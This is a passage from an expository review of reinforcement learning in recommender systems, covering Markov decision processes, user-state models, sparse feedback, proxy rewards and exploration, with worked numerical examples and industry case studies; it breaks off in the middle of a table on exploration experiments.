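# Reinforcement learning in recommender systems: tracking user interests, sparse feedback and the risks of optimising engagement

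## What a recommender does and what reinforcement learning adds

A recommender system is software that selects a few items from a large catalogue to show to a particular user, such as the next video on YouTube, the films on a Netflix home page, the products beside a shopping cart or the posts in a social feed. *An MDP-Based Recommender System* (Shani, Heckerman and Brafman, 2005) describes how early systems asked people to grade items and then suggested to each person what others with similar taste had liked, a technique called collaborative filtering. Later systems mostly inferred preferences from behaviour instead, assuming that people like what they buy.

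Most large recommenders now use neural networks to predict how a user will respond to an item. Some also use reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of machine learning in which a program takes actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. RL is attractive because a recommendation has effects beyond the click. It may open up a new interest or bore the user into leaving, and a system that predicts only the click cannot account for either.

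### From catalogue to screen

Large platforms split recommendation into stages because running their best model over the whole catalogue at every visit would take too long. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) described YouTube as having on the order of a billion users and a hundred million items. A production recommender often has only tens of milliseconds to answer. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) already described the division into candidate generation and ranking as classic.

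Candidate generation is the coarse stage that uses less computation, and at YouTube it cut the hundred million items to a few hundred. One common design uses a pair of neural networks. One network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, the other does the same for each item, and the system retrieves the items whose numbers best match the user's. The notes to X's published code (X, 2026) describe this method for finding posts from accounts the user does not follow. The ranker, a model that needs more computation, then uses data about the user and each remaining candidate to predict several possible responses, and combines the predictions into a score. The top-scoring items appear together on the screen as a slate. Platforms also filter the candidates. X removes duplicates, posts already seen and posts from blocked accounts before scoring, and deleted posts, spam and violent material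 afterwards. The number of candidates varies by platform. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* describes a lightweight model that picks roughly 10 to 100 short videos before the main predictions begin.

Then the user watches to the end, skips, leaves a comment or closes the app. The system logs what it showed and how the user responded, and engineers periodically train a new model on the log and deploy it. So each version of the recommender largely determines the data the next one learns from.

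### Learning from the log

Recommenders usually learn from such a log through supervised learning. Each record pairs a user and an item with an outcome, such as a click or four minutes of watching, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the recorded outcomes. Records are plentiful and errors are easy to measure. But the network predicts only the immediate response, which is why Ie and colleagues call such recommenders myopic. Supervised learning by itself also gives the system no reason to show an item just to find out how people respond to it.

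A contextual bandit algorithm balances showing the item that looks best against trying uncertain ones, for instance by adding a bonus to an item's estimate when few people have seen it. The name comes from the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines must spend some pulls learning which pays best. In recommendation, each item is a machine, the context is the description of the user, and the system sees the payoff only of the item it showed. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, note that such methods have worked in news recommendation and display advertising. In the standard bandit problem, though, the current choice does not affect who turns up in the next round or what mood they are in. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems*, leave bandits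 out as different from full RL.

Full RL connects each record to the ones that follow it for the same user, and credits a recommendation with a share of what came later. Shani and colleagues give the example of a shop that can suggest either a video camera, which the customer will buy with probability 0.5, or a video recorder, with probability 0.6. The camera may still be the better suggestion, even if the sale itself makes less profit, because camera owners come back for accessories. Their bookshop data contained a less obvious case, in which related items led to different later purchases. People who bought novels by Roger Zelazny, a science-fiction writer who often used mythological themes, often went on to buy books on Greek or Hindu mythology, but the reverse did not appear to happen.

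### The recommendation problem as a Markov decision process

The standard mathematical form for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of decisions taken one after another under uncertainty. It has five parts. On a video site they look like this:

- The state, s, is the system's summary of a user at one moment. It holds recent recommendations and what the user did with them, more stable facts such as declared interests, and circumstances such as the time of day.
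- The action, a, is the recommendation: one video in the simplest version, a whole slate in practice.
- The transition probability, P(s′ | s, a), is the chance that a user in state s who receives recommendation a will next be in state s′. It covers whether the person watches, what the person's history looks like afterwards, and whether the session ends. Nobody knows these probabilities in advance.
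- The reward, r(s, a), is the number that the system collects at that step, for example minutes watched. In YouTube's REINFORCE system, which uses RL to generate candidates, a recommended video that nobody clicks earns zero.
- The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. A reward one step ahead counts γ times its face value, two steps ahead γ² times, and so on.

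Chen, Yao and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Recommender Systems* that when the discount factor γ is 0, only the immediate reward matters. Values near 1 give future rewards much more weight. Because users visit a home page at irregular intervals, Ie and colleagues discounted rewards by elapsed time instead of the number of steps. A reward tomorrow therefore counts for less than one in ten minutes, even if each is the next event in the log.

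"Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything in the past that bears on the future, which real users do not satisfy exactly. Shani and colleagues represented each customer by their last three purchases. Ie and colleagues reused the inputs of YouTube's existing ranker, arguing that features rich enough to predict the next response are usually rich enough to predict the next state as well. Strictly, each user is a separate MDP with separate transition probabilities, but almost no user generates enough data to learn from alone, so systems pool users and rely on the state to tell them apart. In RL terms, the recommender is the agent and the user is the environment it acts on.

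A policy is the rule that gives the probability of recommending each item in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from some moment onward:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Two functions measure how good things are under a given policy. The state value V(s) is the expected return when a user is in state s and the system follows the policy from there. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the system first recommends a, whatever the policy would have done, and follows the policy afterwards. A single equation ties them together:

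Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states. A myopic ranker estimates only the term r(s, a). Everything after the plus sign is what RL adds.

### A worked example

Suppose a site has only two kinds of video, A and B. Showing A gives a reward of 1.0 and a 70% chance that the user continues. Showing B gives a reward of 0.8 and a 90% chance that the user continues. A user who stops brings no further reward. The chance of stopping keeps the expected total reward finite, so the discount factor γ can be 1.

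A ranker that maximises the immediate reward shows A every time. The value of doing so satisfies V = 1.0 + 0.7V, which gives V = 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3. Showing B every time gives 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. Always showing A is worth less than half as much because the average session lasts about 3.3 videos under A and 10 under B.

An RL system can discover this without ever having tried a session of only B. Suppose it has always shown A, apart from an occasional B as an experiment, and has learned that the user's state is worth about 3.3. Then Q(B) = 0.8 + 0.9 × 3.3, or about 3.8, which is more than the 3.3 for A. The system switches to B, the value of the state rises to 8, and the new estimate for A is 1.0 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.6. This is still below the 8 for B, so the system keeps choosing B and the learning is finished. Many RL methods alternate in this way between estimating the values of the current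 policy and picking the action with the highest Q.

The answer depends on numbers that the designers have to choose or estimate. If they add a discount factor below about 0.59, A is the better choice again. If B's true continuation rate is 75% rather than 90%, its total falls to 3.2 and A is slightly better, so an error of 15 percentage points in a quantity learned from noisy logs would reverse the policy. The arithmetic is also the same whether people stay for B because they enjoy it or because they find it hard to stop.

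The calculation is far larger for real slates. Three hundred candidates yield more than 10¹⁸ different sets of ten, and no system could learn a separate value for each. Ie and colleagues simplified the problem with two assumptions: a user consumes at most one item from a slate, and both the reward and the user's next state depend only on the item consumed. The value of a slate is then the average of the long-run values of the user picking each item, weighted by the probability of each pick, with "picks nothing" counted as an item. The system has to learn values only for single items, and it can get the probabilities from the click predictions that the platform already makes. A thumbnail that arouses curiosity without getting a click violates the second assumption. Ie and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the assumption as a reasonable simplification where such effects are small.

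### From a bookshop to generative models

Shani and colleagues built one of the first commercial recommenders of this kind for Mitos, an Israeli online bookshop with more than 15,000 items. They randomly assigned shoppers to either the MDP system or a model that only predicted the next purchase. Average profit per user session, excluding the first purchase, was 28% higher in the MDP group. But when they reshuffled the shoppers at random, 8% of the reshuffles produced a gap at least as large, so the evidence is weaker than the 28% figure suggests. They also simulated shoppers using the transition probabilities learned on the site. In the simulation, the optimal policy earned 118.5 shekels a session, compared with 117.0 for recommending the most likely purchases and 116.1 for maximising immediate expected profit. The measures differ somewhat, but the simulated gain was only one or two per cent,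 so much of the live difference may have been luck.

Lin and colleagues found only a few papers a year on RL in recommender systems between 2005 and 2017, but more from 2018, when researchers began to combine RL with deep neural networks that can estimate values over enormous numbers of states and items. That year, one team trained a system to recommend whole pages of products and tested it on a simulator built from user logs, and another described several uses of RL at Facebook.

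In 2019 YouTube reported live results for the REINFORCE candidate generator and for a ranker, tested by Ie and colleagues, that used predicted long-term engagement instead of predicted immediate engagement. Over three weeks, the small share of users who received the new ranker's recommendations had consistently more engagement time per session than the control group, and the difference was statistically significant. The old and new rankers had the same network structure and inputs, so the test isolates the effect of changing the objective unusually well. The new ranker made one round of improvement over the existing policy, as in the switch from A to B. It raised engagement, which it was trained to do, but the test did not establish whether users were better off.

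Opinions differ on how much RL achieved in this period. Lin and colleagues write that RL methods clearly outperform supervised ones. They cite tests on Amazon data in which an RL method listed a relevant beauty product in 14.6% of cases, against 9.3% for the best supervised method. Such tests check whether a list contains purchases already on record, so they don't show that a policy does better over weeks with live users. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), by engineers at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, describes the impact of RL in traditional multi-stage recommenders as limited. OneRec replaces the separate stages with one model that generates recommendations directly, and it handled about a quarter of requests in the company's main apps. By 2026 this generative approach had become a research field. *ReCast* (2026) traces how it moved from recommending through text to generating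 coded item identifiers, with RL as a later training stage. In *More Than a Score*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) add feedback in words about what is wrong with a candidate, but they tested the idea on Amazon reviews, not on a live platform.

### Feeds that do not use reinforcement learning to rank

Many large platforms still rank items by weighted supervised predictions rather than RL. In X's code, as released in May 2026, a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, uses the user's history to predict the probability of fifteen actions on each post, including liking, replying, reposting, blocking the author and reporting the post. The main score is the sum of each probability times a weight, which is positive for actions such as likes and negative for blocks and reports. This formula includes no estimate of what the user will do on later visits. Later steps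 adjust the score for variety and for posts from outside the user's network.

The weights still reflect what the platform wants. In a file from the code that Twitter (now X) published in 2023, a reply was worth 27 retweets and a like was worth half a retweet, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, an analysis by New York University's CSMaP. With those weights, a post that provokes argument can easily outrank one that people like without replying, even without RL.

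Facebook's short-video feed also uses a formula in its last ranking stage. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how engineers added to this "final value formula" a model that predicts how users would answer a survey about their interests. Meta reports that each such use of the survey model improved user retention, a measure of whether people come back. So a platform whose ranker predicts only immediate responses can still pursue long-term engagement, because engineers can try several versions and keep the ones that bring more users back.

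## How the system keeps track of a user's changing interests

The state in Shani and colleagues' bookshop was only the user's last three purchases. Neural recommenders, with or without RL, summarise a person's whole history as a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and recompute it as the person clicks, watches and buys. Each item also has a vector, called its embedding. Training adjusts the numbers in the embeddings, which have no individually assigned meanings, until they are useful for prediction. This tends to put items that attract the same people near each other.

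### YouTube's recurrent update

The REINFORCE candidate generator that Chen and colleagues built for YouTube contains a recurrent neural network, which processes a history one event at a time and carries a single vector forward. The vector starts as all zeros. After each event the network computes

s′ = z ⊙ tanh(s) + i ⊙ tanh(Wu)

Here s is the old state, s′ is the new one, u is the embedding of the latest item and W is a table of learned weights. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. The vectors z and i are gates, with entries between 0 and 1. The gate z sets how much of the old state is kept, and i sets how much of the latest item is added.

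The network calculates both gates afresh at every step:

z = σ(U₁s + W₁u + b₁) and i = σ(U₂s + W₂u + b₂)

where σ squeezes numbers into the range from 0 to 1 and the other letters are learned weights. The gates therefore depend on the old state and the latest item together, so the same video can move one viewer's state a lot and another's hardly at all. The page, the device and the time of the event also go in as inputs.

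To turn the state into recommendations, the system gives each item a second vector, v, and multiplies it with the state coordinate by coordinate. The sum of those products, s·v, is the item's score. A softmax then converts the scores into a policy:

π(a | s) = exp(s·vₐ / T) / Σ exp(s·v_b / T)

where the sum runs over all items b. The temperature T is normally 1, and a higher value spreads the probability more evenly. With millions of items the full sum takes too long at serving time, so YouTube retrieves the items with the highest scores and calculates probabilities over those alone. Training adjusts the embeddings, gates and item vectors together to raise the expected return, with a correction for the fact that older recommenders produced the data.

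A two-dimensional example shows the update at work. Suppose the first coordinate happens to stand for cooking and the second for football. To keep the arithmetic short, fix the gates at z = 0.7 and i = 0.5, and let tanh(Wu) be (0.9, 0) for a cooking video and (0, 0.9) for a football video. After a long run of cooking videos the state settles near (0.98, 0). Then the user watches a football video. The cooking coordinate falls to 0.7 × tanh(0.98), or 0.53, and the football coordinate rises to 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. If the catalogue holds only two items, with vectors (3, 0) for cooking and (0, 3) for football, the policy changes as follows:

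| Latest event | State (cooking, football) | Chance of recommending cooking | Chance of recommending football |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many cooking videos | (0.98, 0.00) | 95% | 5% |
| First football video | (0.53, 0.45) | 56% | 44% |
| Second football video | (0.34, 0.75) | 23% | 77% |
| Third football video | (0.23, 0.89) | 12% | 88% |

The gates determine how quickly the system responds to new interests. With z = 0.9 and i = 0.2, the same three football videos would leave the chance of cooking at 47%. This slower setting suits a cook who watched a few matches during a tournament, while the faster one suits a cook who has changed hobbies.

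### What transformers changed

A recurrent network can use information about the past only if that information is preserved through every later update. In the example, ten football videos in a row would shrink the cooking coordinate to about 0.02, so years of watching cooking videos would have almost no influence on the next recommendation. Real networks have many more coordinates and can learn to preserve some of them, but they still have this limitation.

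A transformer works directly from the list of past events. It uses a calculation called attention to give each event a weight, then takes their weighted sum, so a cooking video from last winter can directly affect tonight's prediction. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) used a transformer for the state of an RL music recommender. They trained it on sequences of 512 events from Yambda-5B, a public dataset of five billion interactions. The policy is still a softmax over products of state and item vectors, much as at YouTube. They tested it only offline.

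In a standard transformer, every event in a user's history attends to every earlier one, so doubling the length of the history roughly quadruples the computation. Much recent engineering aims to avoid this growth, mostly in systems that predict clicks or completed views and don't use RL. But an RL policy could use the same kind of user model, and it also needs a way to select which parts of a history to keep.

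*Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) describes how Yandex's advertising system uses two transformers to track a user's interests. A large one processes up to 8,192 events in the background and stores the result as one vector. A small one processes the latest events when a request comes in. On the team's measure of prediction error, the small model with 200 recent events improved the existing click predictor by 7.0%. Adding the stored vector raised the gain to 12.3%, so older events carried a good deal of information that recent ones did not. Running a large model over the full history at request time would have given a 16.2% gain, but it was too slow to deploy.

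*SequenceO1* (Guan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for the Chinese short-video app Douyin. The model uses histories of up to 100,000 events, which a user can accumulate in a year. It spreads each event over about a thousand learned slots and adds up the contributions to each slot. The resulting summary has a fixed size and does not depend on which video the system is scoring, so Douyin can store it and reuse it for later requests. In a month-long live test, watch time rose by 1.5% and completed views by 2.3%, while dislikes fell by 7.0%. The control group already had a system that clustered old behaviour and looked up the relevant parts, so the test measured only the improvement over an existing way of using long histories.

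### Recent interests and lasting ones

Both systems treat recent events separately, and Douyin keeps the latest 10,000 in full beside the sketch. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *MuSeR*, describe a more gradual scheme at the Chinese internet company Baidu. It keeps recent actions one by one, merges older ones in groups of 16 and merges the oldest in groups of 64. The system refreshes its long-term vectors in the background, computes a short-term vector at each request and blends them:

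final state = β × short-term + (1 − β) × long-term

At Baidu, β depends on how busy the servers are, rather than on how fast a person's interests are changing. In live tests, this method and several other changes together raised daily active users by 0.26% and session time by 0.89%.

The recent part of the history does not seem to need many events. *X-split Argus* (Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) shortened the recent window in another advertising system and left the compressed long-term history unchanged. Cutting the window from 256 events to 64 raised the prediction error by only 0.03%, which is within the noise, and cutting it to 8 raised the error by 0.34%. The window may need to be longer on a video feed, where people get through far more items.

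### Several interests at once

A single vector is a poor way to represent someone with unrelated interests. After the first football video in the example, the state was (0.53, 0.45). If the catalogue also included a video about the food sold at football grounds, with the vector (2.1, 2.1), that video would score about 2.1, against 1.6 for cooking and 1.4 for football. It would rank first, although the user has shown no interest in the combination.

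Multi-interest models give each user several vectors. *Synergizing Implicit and Explicit User Interests* (2025) describes a system at Pinterest that scores an item by its best match with any of them. For a user with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cooking and football videos would each score 3 and the video about food at football grounds only 2.1.

Several of a user's vectors can end up representing the same interest. To prevent this, Baidu's training penalises vectors that point in similar directions. Snap's *SetMIR*, an advertising system, matches each interest to a single vector during training. It also predicts which vectors a given user needs, since some people have only one or two interests worth searching for. *SetMIR* (2026) reports 33% fewer searches of the catalogue per request than earlier learned methods, and a 3.1% higher overall conversion rate when Snap added it to its live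 system.

### Time, context and unprompted searches

The order and timing of events can reveal a change that totals miss. *SIFT* (Dabriwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at Airbnb that suggests search filters such as "pool" or "crib". The previous system relied on counts over fixed periods, but the team points out that counts over a long window can't distinguish a guest who began searching for cribs three days ago from one who has searched for them steadily for ten months. The new model processes the searches in order and represents each date as a point on a circle, so that late December lies next to early January.

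A user's choices can vary with context even when their tastes stay the same. Someone may want short clips on a phone in the morning and a film on a television at night. If the device and the hour are inputs, the model can learn the two habits separately instead of treating each evening's choice as a new interest.

Designers also have to decide whether to include what people do unprompted. Matveev and colleagues include a user's own searches for tracks in the state but do not count them as actions, because the policy controls only the recommendations. At Yandex, adding clicks on ordinary search results to a history of advertising events raised the gain in prediction from 8.5% to 11.0%. Searches also reveal interests that the recommender has missed, because people can search for things it has not shown them.

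### What to do with a skip

Chen and colleagues leave unclicked videos out of the state update, on the assumption that users rarely notice them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Recommendation with Explicit User-Item Interactions Modeling* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) likewise builds the state from recent items that the user liked. In such a system, a user can ignore five football videos in a row without changing the state used to choose the next video.

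In Liu and colleagues' data on film and music ratings, people tended to rate an item higher after giving several high ratings and lower after giving several low ones. This suggests that a run of disliked items can lower the next rating, though some of the pattern may come from differences between generous and harsh raters rather than from changing moods.

DEERS (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2018, *Recommendations with Negative Feedback via Pairwise Deep Reinforcement Learning*) was an early attempt to use skips. It kept a positive state, built from the last 10 items a shopper clicked or ordered, and a negative state, built from the last 10 the shopper skipped. A recurrent network summarised each list. One stack of layers processed the candidate item with the positive state, and another processed it with the negative state. The last layers combined the results into an estimate of Q, the long-run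 value of recommending the item. An extra term in training pushed apart the values of two items in the same category when the shopper had clicked or ordered one and skipped the other. An order earned a reward of 5, a click 1 and a skip 0.

The team used a million sessions from September 2017 from the Chinese retailer JD.com. When DEERS reranked the items in recorded sessions, it put those that users had clicked or ordered nearer the top than a version that ignored skips did. It also collected more reward in a simulator. But a version that fed skips and clicks together into one ordinary network did worse in the simulator than the version that ignored skips. Skips far outnumber clicks and can outweigh them, so DEERS needed to process the two separately. The simulator's architecture was much the same as that of DEERS, which may have inflated its results, and there was no live test.

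Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that a shopper may never have looked at a skipped item. Newer systems usually attach the response to each event, so one sequence holds both good and bad outcomes. Matveev and colleagues' system records how much of each past track the user played and whether they liked it. Ploshkin and colleagues also set the training target for an unclicked ad slightly above zero, because the user may not have seen it, which cut the prediction error by 0.18%.

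### How fast interests drift

The most direct measurement comes from Airbnb, where Dabriwal and colleagues compared each guest's filters in two separate twelve-month periods, matched for season. The most-used filter changed for 60–65% of guests, and the two top-five lists shared 2.65 filters on average. Some of this change is probably noise, since a guest who searches only a few times a year can easily have a different favourite by chance. Some of it reflects different trips. For some guests, for instance, the crib filter went from unused to most used.

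*Textual User Taste* (2026) tested written profiles of users' tastes and found them nearly identical after seven days, with a similarity of 0.955 out of 1. But about 94% of the inputs had not changed either, so the test could not show how quickly a profile would adapt if the user's interests changed.

*MEMOIR* (2026) measures how much each user's interests drift, using changes in item categories, changes in average ratings and the share of items that are new to the user. On Amazon reviews, its model, designed to handle drift, ranked items better than a rival model for the users who drifted most and for those who drifted least. The rival did better for the half in between, and *MEMOIR* does not explain why.

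Interactions across a whole platform also change over time. *Knowledge-Geometry Decoupling* (2026) compared each day's interactions on an industrial platform with those of a fixed starting day and found that the difference kept growing. New items and new users would produce such a trend even if nobody's taste changed.

Two things can therefore go out of date: the vector that describes the user and the model that interprets it. At Yandex, using a user vector five days old reduced the gain in prediction by 0.38 percentage points, while using a model six months old reduced it by 3.40 points. Ovchinnikov and colleagues conclude that retraining the model matters much more than refreshing the vectors, but their comparison sets five days against six months. If both losses grew steadily, the daily loss from the old vector was about four times that from the old model. The results do support the view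 that a vector a few days old does little harm in this system.

Updating users' histories is not enough to make up for an outdated model. When Ploshkin and colleagues froze their model's weights but kept updating the histories, its advantage over the production system shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day. That is a noticeable loss for a model whose advantage in the main test was 0.81%. The team now retrains it every day.

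### What the state cannot tell

The system calculates the state from the log, so two people with the same log get the same state even if they had different reasons for what they did. One may have clicked on a football video because they love the game, and the other because the thumbnail was misleading. Recording how long people watch helps to separate these cases, but not to separate people who enjoy a video from people who find it hard to stop watching.

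The state also does not show whether an interest changed on its own or because of the recommendations. The user in the worked example may have taken up football, or the recommender may have kept offering football until the cooking videos disappeared. The state ends at (0.23, 0.89) either way. Unprompted searches help a little, but a search for a team may itself follow from a video that the system recommended a month earlier. To distinguish the two cases, a platform would need to know what the same person would have watched under other recommendations, which no single history contains. Randomised experiments can estimate only the average effect across many people. The distinction matters more in RL than in click prediction because an RL policy chooses recommendations partly for the states they lead to. A later section analyses this problem in causal terms.

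Finally, a log may combine the activity of several people. Yandex can link a registered user's activity across devices, but it identifies an anonymous user only by device. Registered users had about 1,200 events each, against 550 for anonymous ones, and the gain in prediction was 18.2% against 13.3%. Ovchinnikov and colleagues attribute the difference to the longer histories. Device sharing may also contribute, and their figures cannot separate the two effects. If one member of a household cooks and another follows football, a single state will fall somewhere between their interests. A multi-interest model can represent both, but it still has to infer who is using the device from the hour and the last few clicks.

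## How little users tell the system, and how exploration gets more

A recommender's log can contain billions of events and still hold little evidence about what people want. Engineers call such data sparse, a word they use for three separate problems: most users never respond to most items, informative responses such as likes are rare, and users could respond only to items that an earlier recommender had chosen.

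### Empty cells, rare likes and selected records

In a table with a row for every user and a column for every item, where each response fills one cell, almost all the cells stay empty. The best-known example is the set of film ratings that Netflix released in 2006 for a public contest, the Netflix Prize. By the contest's own counts, about 480,000 people gave 100 million ratings to 17,770 films, which fills about 1.2% of the cells, although Chen and colleagues put the figure at 0.1% in their paper on YouTube's REINFORCE system. Short-video data are sparser. In *KuaiRand*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) released a month of records for 27,285 users of Kuaishou's app. These users received about 12,000 recommendations each, but the records cover 32 million videos, so at most 0.04% of the cells have an entry. Embeddings make this problem manageable by letting the system predict how someone will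 respond to a video they have never seen, based on whether people with similar histories enjoyed it.

Even a recorded interaction may not contain much information. In Yambda-5B, the music dataset that Matveev and colleagues used, listeners liked only 1.13% of tracks. For the rest, the system has to infer interest from how long they listened, but people may let a track play because they enjoy it or because they have left the room.

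The records are also a biased sample, a problem researchers call exposure bias. A cell may be empty because the old recommender predicted that the user would dislike the item, so it didn't show the item. If that prediction was wrong, the log has no evidence of the mistake. Collecting more data from the same recommender doesn't help, since it keeps leaving out the same items.

Gao and colleagues collected a better sample by intervening in the live Kuaishou app. For about two weeks, each time the app prepared a list of videos, there was a fixed probability that it would replace one with a video drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. Users were unaware of the experiment. The app logged twelve kinds of response, including likes and viewing time, to 1,186,059 of these insertions. Earlier datasets of this kind were much smaller or lacked user identities. For one of them, from Yahoo, 5,400 people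 each rated ten random items. The Kuaishou data are still somewhat selective, because the team sampled more than 200,000 users but kept only those who had seen at least ten random videos, which favours people who use the app a lot.

### What it costs to learn from likes

Suppose listeners like one track on 1.13% of plays and another 10% more often, on 1.243%. A common rule of thumb gives the number of plays of each track that it takes to tell two such rates apart:

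n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²

where p is the base rate and d is the difference. The factor of 16 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Here d is 0.00113, and the formula gives about 140,000 plays of each track. A 50% gap would take only about 5,600, because the requirement falls with the square of the difference.

More common responses need far less data. If half of all plays reach the end of the track, detecting a 10% difference in that rate takes 1,600 plays. Kuaishou's random insertions averaged about 156 per video in the pool. They are useful for testing how well a model predicts responses to videos that no recommender chose, but they are too few to show which of two videos people like slightly more.

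A neural recommender uses feedback on one item to predict responses to others with similar embeddings, so likes for one jazz trio affect the predictions for another. The system then needs much less data if the two appeal to the same people. This helps least with a new or unusual item, which has few close neighbours and few plays of its own.

### Adding denser signals

The usual remedy is to add a signal that arrives with every recommendation. Matveev and colleagues reward their music policy with

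r = like + 0.1 × share of track heard

where "like" is 1 or 0 and the share runs from 0 to 1. A single like is worth as much as ten tracks heard in full, so likes appear to dominate. On average they contribute only 0.0113 per track, though, and listening contributes more as soon as the average share heard exceeds 11.3%. If people hear half of a typical track, listening contributes 0.05, more than four times as much as likes.

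The policy learns from differences in reward between tracks. A track that doubles the chance of a like gains 0.0113 in expected reward, the same as a track that people play for an extra 11.3% of its length. Differences in listening are also easier to detect, so the policy is trained largely on listening time, a proxy reward, even though the formula seems to put likes first. Raising the weight on likes to 5 would make the two contributions roughly equal, but most of the reward's random variation comes from likes, so this would bring back the noise that the dense listening signal was meant to overcome.

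Another option is to use the predicted probability of a response as the reward, instead of whether the response occurred. A video with a 3% chance of being saved then gives a reward of 0.03 every time, rather than 1 on rare occasions. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that engineers at Pinterest trained on simulated users. The policy had not improved after 500,000 samples when the reward was 1 for a response and 0 otherwise, but it improved steadily when the reward was the predicted probability.

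The comparison may exaggerate the benefit. Elsewhere, the simulator treats a response as having happened only if its predicted probability passes a threshold such as 0.5. If the 0-or-1 reward followed the same rule, rare responses would almost never have produced a reward. A policy that learns from predicted probabilities also learns the prediction model's mistakes.

### Learning from records that earn no reward

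In REINFORCE, the size of each training step is proportional to the return, so a recommendation with a return of zero has no direct effect on the policy. YouTube's system leaves such records out of policy training. When rewards are sparse, this wastes most of the log.

An auxiliary loss puts those records to use. The network that computes the user's state gets a second output, which predicts how the user will respond to each item, and training minimises

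total loss = RL loss + λ × prediction error

where λ sets the importance of the second task. A skipped video now changes the state network even though it brings no reward, because the network has to predict the skip. The hope is that a state good enough to predict responses is also a good basis for choosing recommendations. Lin and colleagues recommend this approach because feedback is scarce, and cite a system that predicts whether the response will be positive or negative.

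The 2021 survey by Chen and colleagues describes a version that also identifies users with little activity and updates the policy more often on data from active users. This makes training more efficient, because they supply more rewards, but it fits the policy more closely to the people who already use the service most.

RecoMind takes the idea further by starting from a supervised model already trained to predict responses. Ben Ayed and colleagues copied its weights into the network that estimates long-run value, so that network at first ranked videos by their immediate reward. A network that started with random weights had not reached that initial level of performance after 500,000 iterations.

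### Tolerated clicks and survey answers

Some of the more common signals are misleading. In *DEERS*, skips supplied evidence that clicks alone did not, and a click can also hide a bad experience. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) call it "tolerance" when someone opens an item out of curiosity, realises it is not what they wanted and carries on anyway. In two surveys, of 6,644 and 3,864 people, respondents described this as a recurring source of wasted time and frustration. In logs from shopping and video platforms, behaviour that suggested tolerance, such as clicking without buying or watching only briefly, was associated with lower activity.

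The team then changed the training labels on a video platform with millions of users, so that such clicks counted as weak evidence instead of full successes. Next-day retention, the share of users who came back the following day, rose by up to 0.67%. That was the largest gain across several deployments, so the typical gain was probably smaller. The change only reinterpreted data the platform already had, which takes less effort than collecting more.

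Likes are not always sincere either. Zou and colleagues cite research in which people clicked, liked or hid items to steer the algorithm, even when their actions did not reflect their interest in those items.

Platforms can also ask users directly, with questions such as "Was this worth your time?" An answer is closer to the outcome that matters than a click is, but few people answer, and those who do may differ from those who don't. If 60% of users are satisfied, and 3% of satisfied users answer a survey but only 1% of dissatisfied users do, then 82% of the answers will come from satisfied users. Surveying ten times as many people would make this figure look more precise without correcting the bias.

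The choice of whom to ask can add to the bias. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, surveyed thousands of American users of a Google video platform about interest labels written by a language model. More than 80% thought the label was a very or extremely close summary of a group of videos they had watched, and 71% expressed strong interest in more videos on the topic. But the survey covered only people active in the previous week, and they rated a label only if they remembered watching the videos. It therefore missed people who had left the platform or found the videos forgettable.

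If a platform knows what makes people more likely to answer surveys, it can give extra weight to answers from groups that respond less. In the example above, this would work if satisfaction affected response rates only through something in the log, such as how often people visit, but not if dissatisfied people ignore surveys for reasons the log doesn't capture. A model that predicts survey answers for everyone, as Meta's does for Facebook Reels, lets the platform use predicted answers for every recommendation, but it also extends any uncorrected bias to the users who never replied.

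### Exploring on a live service

The recommender can't learn from these signals how people would respond to items they never see, so it has to show them some. The simplest method, called ε-greedy, usually shows the item that looks best but shows a random one with a small probability ε. This works in a game, where a bad move wastes only computing time. On YouTube, a video picked at random from millions could be unsuitable for the viewer or in a language they don't speak. Chen and colleagues rule the method out because it would probably produce inappropriate recommendations and a bad experience. It is also inefficient, since most random videos would only confirm that the user isn't interested. Kuaishou could insert random videos because it first filtered the pool, and even then it replaced only one video in a list.

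YouTube instead uses Boltzmann exploration, which samples from the softmax policy rather than always taking the highest scores. In the cooking and football example, the policy gave football a 5% chance after a long run of cooking videos, so Boltzmann exploration would sometimes show that user football, while a deterministic system never would. Raising the temperature T from 1 to 2 increases the chance to 19%.

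The system calculates probabilities for a shortlist of high-scoring videos, which is much longer than the list it shows. It shows the few most probable videos and fills the remaining places by sampling from the rest of the shortlist. This limits the risk of a very bad recommendation, but if the model wrongly leaves a video off the shortlist, the system can't show it and learn from users' responses.

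Chen and colleagues first tested whether exploration immediately reduced viewing time. They gave some users sampled recommendations and others the top-scoring ones, both from the same model, and found no statistically significant difference.

To measure the benefit, they needed a different design. In an ordinary A/B test, both models can learn from everyone's data, so the control model would also profit from the exploration. The team therefore divided users into groups of 90%, 5% and 5%:

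| Group | Recommendations | Data that trained the model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of users | Top-scoring videos | The 90% group and the first 5% group |
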